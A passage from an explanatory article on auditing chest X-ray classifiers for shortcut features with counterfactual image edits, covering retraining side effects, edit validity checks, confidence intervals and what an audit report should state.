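When the team repeated the audit on the new model, most of the shifts were much smaller, but some remained. Adding oedema still raised the pneumonia score by a median of 23 points, and the model still predicted pneumonia too often after a lung mass was added. However, the new model had trained on RoentMod images, so it may have learned how to handle RoentMod's edits specifically. A more independent test would use real X-rays, for instance to compare false alarms for hernia in patients with and without a lung mass.

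The retraining also introduced the reverse error. Because RoentMod had added only one disease to each training image, the new model tended to score a disease too low when another was present. A patient with a lung mass and fluid around the lung could get a lower score for the fluid because of the mass. Cooke and colleagues call the effect slight and suggest adding several diseases to some images or recalibrating the scores. It still matters because very ill patients often have several findings at once, and missing one may do more harm than raising a false alarm.

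### What an audit report should state

An audit report should describe the suspected features precisely enough for someone else to repeat the test. RoentMod's prompts included "left upper lobe mass" and "right pleural effusion", so the audit tested masses and effusions in those specific locations, not in general.

The most useful number for the edits is the share that passes every check. *Spatially Gated Diffusion for Localized Counterfactual Chest Radiograph Editing* (Afaq and Raza, 2026) counts an edit as valid only if the output is usable, the requested change is present, nothing else has changed and the image quality is acceptable. Its editing method made the requested change in 97.4% of 2,400 cases and passed all four checks in 93.5%. Two readers who didn't know which method had produced each image reviewed 240 of the cases, and the figure was 93.3% after they settled disagreements.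 By the same standard, RoentMod's success rate for oedema falls from 97% to at most 8%, because most of those edits also enlarged the heart.

The report should also give the response of a reference model, or state that there was none. Cooke and colleagues had no such model for off-target disease. The output of TorchXRayVision (NIH) changed less than that of some of the other models, but it may be less sensitive to disease.

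Changes in predictions and performance both need confidence intervals. Cooke and colleagues report interquartile ranges with their median shifts, but these describe how much the shifts vary between images, not how precise the median is. The calculation should also account for the dependence between edits of the same patient's X-ray. Afaq and Raza do this by treating all of a patient's images as one cluster.

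Cooke and colleagues couldn't measure a change in performance on the edited images, because every original was normal and the diseases they hadn't prompted for had no proper positive cases. An auditor who wants to know whether a lung mass makes a pneumonia model less accurate should add the mass to X-rays with and without pneumonia, then compare the AUROC before and after.

| Item | What to state | In the RoentMod audit |
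|---|---|---|
| Suspected shortcuts | Each feature, its definition and the exact edit | Six diseases, one prompt for each |
| Edit checks | Share of edits that pass all checks, who judged them, and the effect of null edits | Readers' findings for 800 images; no null edits reported |
| Reference model | How its developers ensured that it ignores the feature, and its response | None |
| Change in predictions | Signed and absolute change, share of diagnoses that flip, and confidence intervals | Median percentile shift with interquartile range |
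| Change in performance | AUROC before and after the edit, with confidence intervals | Not measured on edited images |
| Not tested | Features, patients and types of edit outside the audit | Devices, age, sex, race and view; X-rays that already showed disease; removal of a disease |
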